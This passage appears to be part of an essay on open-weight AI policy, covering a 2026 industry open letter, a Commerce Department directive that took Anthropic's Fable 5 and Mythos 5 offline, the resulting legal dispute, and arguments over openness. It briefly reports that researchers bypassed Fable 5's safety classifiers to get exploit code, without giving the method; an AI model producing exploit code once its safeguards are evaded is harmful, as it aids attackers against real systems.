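On July 24, 2026, 35 companies published an open letter warning Washington not to restrict open models too much. The first signatories included Microsoft, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, linked to the letter in his first post on X. The version in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has more than 200 names, including Nvidia, Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Hugging Face and DoorDash, but not Anthropic.

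The signatories asked the government to:

- give startups and researchers more access to computing;
- invest in shared datasets, tools and ways of evaluating models;
- avoid "premature restrictions" on open models;
- treat distillation as a legitimate technique, and deal with unlawful copying through narrower rules.

They conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders can find and fix faults in a model they can examine. They also warned that if everyone relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure.

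Most of the signatories had something to gain. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing. DoorDash, which had told the House committees that it used 25 families of Chinese models, benefits from cheap models and being able to switch between them. Startups would get some of the computing and data that the letter asks the government to pay for. Anthropic's business is selling access to hosted models, so it has the opposite interest.

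These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they affect what we can infer from the letter. It shows that a large part of the industry would resist a legal ban, unlike the manufacturers in Post's summary of Zittrain, who are only too happy to supply closed products. But none of the signatories promised to release anything, so the letter doesn't show that they will keep models open. Meta signed it in the same month that it began selling access to Muse Spark.

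### The June 2026 directive

The order that took two Anthropic models offline came close to what Zittrain called a "specific injunction", in which an authority requires a maker to change a product that customers already have. Besides the EchoStar case, *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* gives an example from 2001. AOL had included another company's music player in its software in breach of a settlement, and a federal court ordered it to stop customers from completing an online session until a live update had removed the player from their copies.

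Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for general use. Its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block what look like requests for help with a cyber attack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

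Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report.

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive requiring a licence before any foreign national could use two of its models, even inside the United States. The directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Reuters reported this the same day in *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

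Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it argued that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

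The government eased the controls in stages. On June 26 it let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in a letter (Fortune, 2026). On June 30 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and faster warnings about ways around its safeguards.

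#### Was using the model an export?

The directive rested on a disputed idea of what counts as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on its power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also relied on its power to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

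When a customer in Canada sends Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on the provider's servers and only an answer crosses the border. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. The law firm Mayer Brown considered a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented, though it thought the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern.

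The order's secrecy was a separate problem. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government published neither the order nor its reasons. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and some people suspected the government of singling the company out.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On June 23 it sued the US government in a federal court in Washington, claiming that the shutdown had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued that the government had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and interfered with its contractual right to use the model, as MLex's *Anthropic customer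 Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarises. The department dropped the licence requirement a week later, which brought the model back without settling whether remote access is an export.

#### Why the same order could not recall Heron

If the Commerce Department had sent the same letter to Heron's developer, the developer could have taken the file off its own website that evening, but the clinics' Tigrinya version and the farmers' app would have kept working. The department would have had to find everyone with a copy and send each a separate order, and many of them would have been outside its jurisdiction.

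The legal argument for calling it an export would be stronger for Heron than for Fable 5, because a download sends the weights abroad, while a hosted model sends only its answers. But the government has more practical power over Fable 5, where its legal authority is more doubtful.

Downloaded weights could still become tethered through the software that runs them. AOL's customers had the music player on their own computers, and the court could reach it only because AOL's program took updates from the company. An update to a program for running models at home could similarly stop it from loading Heron. People could avoid this by keeping an old version, or by switching to an alternative like llama.cpp if one remains available.

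#### What the episode means for openness and caution

The shutdown is a good argument for open weights. Legion lost a product it depended on because of a secret letter about something it hadn't done, and so did users in every other country. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI's open-weight family. Every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the order had little benefit, because anyone using those other models still had the same abilities.

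The episode also supports caution about releasing weights. If the Amazon researchers had found a way to unlock everything Mythos 5 could do, Anthropic could have cut off every user within hours, trained a better classifier and applied it to all of them at once. It could have done none of this with open weights, and the downloaded file would not have included the classifiers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so publishing the weights of the safer product would have come close to publishing the more dangerous one.

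Krikorian objects that this kind of off switch is less useful than it sounds, because it only affects a company's own customers, and the people Amodei worries about were never customers. The objection holds when an equally capable open-weight model exists. A switch is most useful while a hosted model can do something dangerous that no downloadable model can, and that gap may last only a few months.

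Zittrain's warning about regulators was more accurate here than his prediction about users. He thought tethered products would tempt governments to intervene because it would be so easy, and the department acted three days after the models came out. Axios reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved customers at first. Users hadn't demanded either intervention, and many had complained that Fable 5's safeguards were already too broad.

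### How openness could end without a lockdown

To close the PC, companies would have had to change the machines people used or persuade them to buy different ones, and owners would probably have noticed. Outsiders could also keep an open PC useful for years by writing new programs for it, whatever its maker did.

Open-weight models could fall behind without any such change. Only a few companies can afford to train a leading base model from scratch. If those companies stopped releasing weights, existing copies would keep working and no update would take anything away from them, but they would become outdated. If closed models kept improving at the same pace, the present gap of about three months would grow to about 15 months after one year and 27 months after two. This might not matter to the clinics, since prescriptions would still need the same explanations, but it would matter a great deal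 to a hospital trying to find flaws in its software before attackers did.

Shostack's point that more buyers lower each one's share of a gadget's development cost doesn't carry over to open-weight models. A million more people can download Heron without paying its developer anything, so popularity alone won't fund the next version. The developer needs another reason to release it, such as selling chips, attracting customers to a hosted version or weakening a rival. Those reasons can disappear, as Meta's did when it started selling access to its own model. Chinese developers' reasons could change too, and their government had not settled how to balance openness against security.

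Krikorian argues that power is shifting from models to the "harness", the software around a model that determines what the model can access, remember and do. He compares this to tractors that farmers own but whose software the manufacturer controls. A business might be able to replace the model in its assistant but not take years of stored instructions and records to another supplier. That dependence would resemble Zittrain's tethered appliance more closely than anything that has happened to model weights, and it could develop even if companies kept publishing weights.

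Because open-weight models depend on a few companies, closure is also easier to reverse. A single developer with enough money can distribute a new base model widely within days, without persuading anyone to replace a computer. OpenAI had kept its leading language models closed for years, but it released the open-weight gpt-oss the month after Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful.
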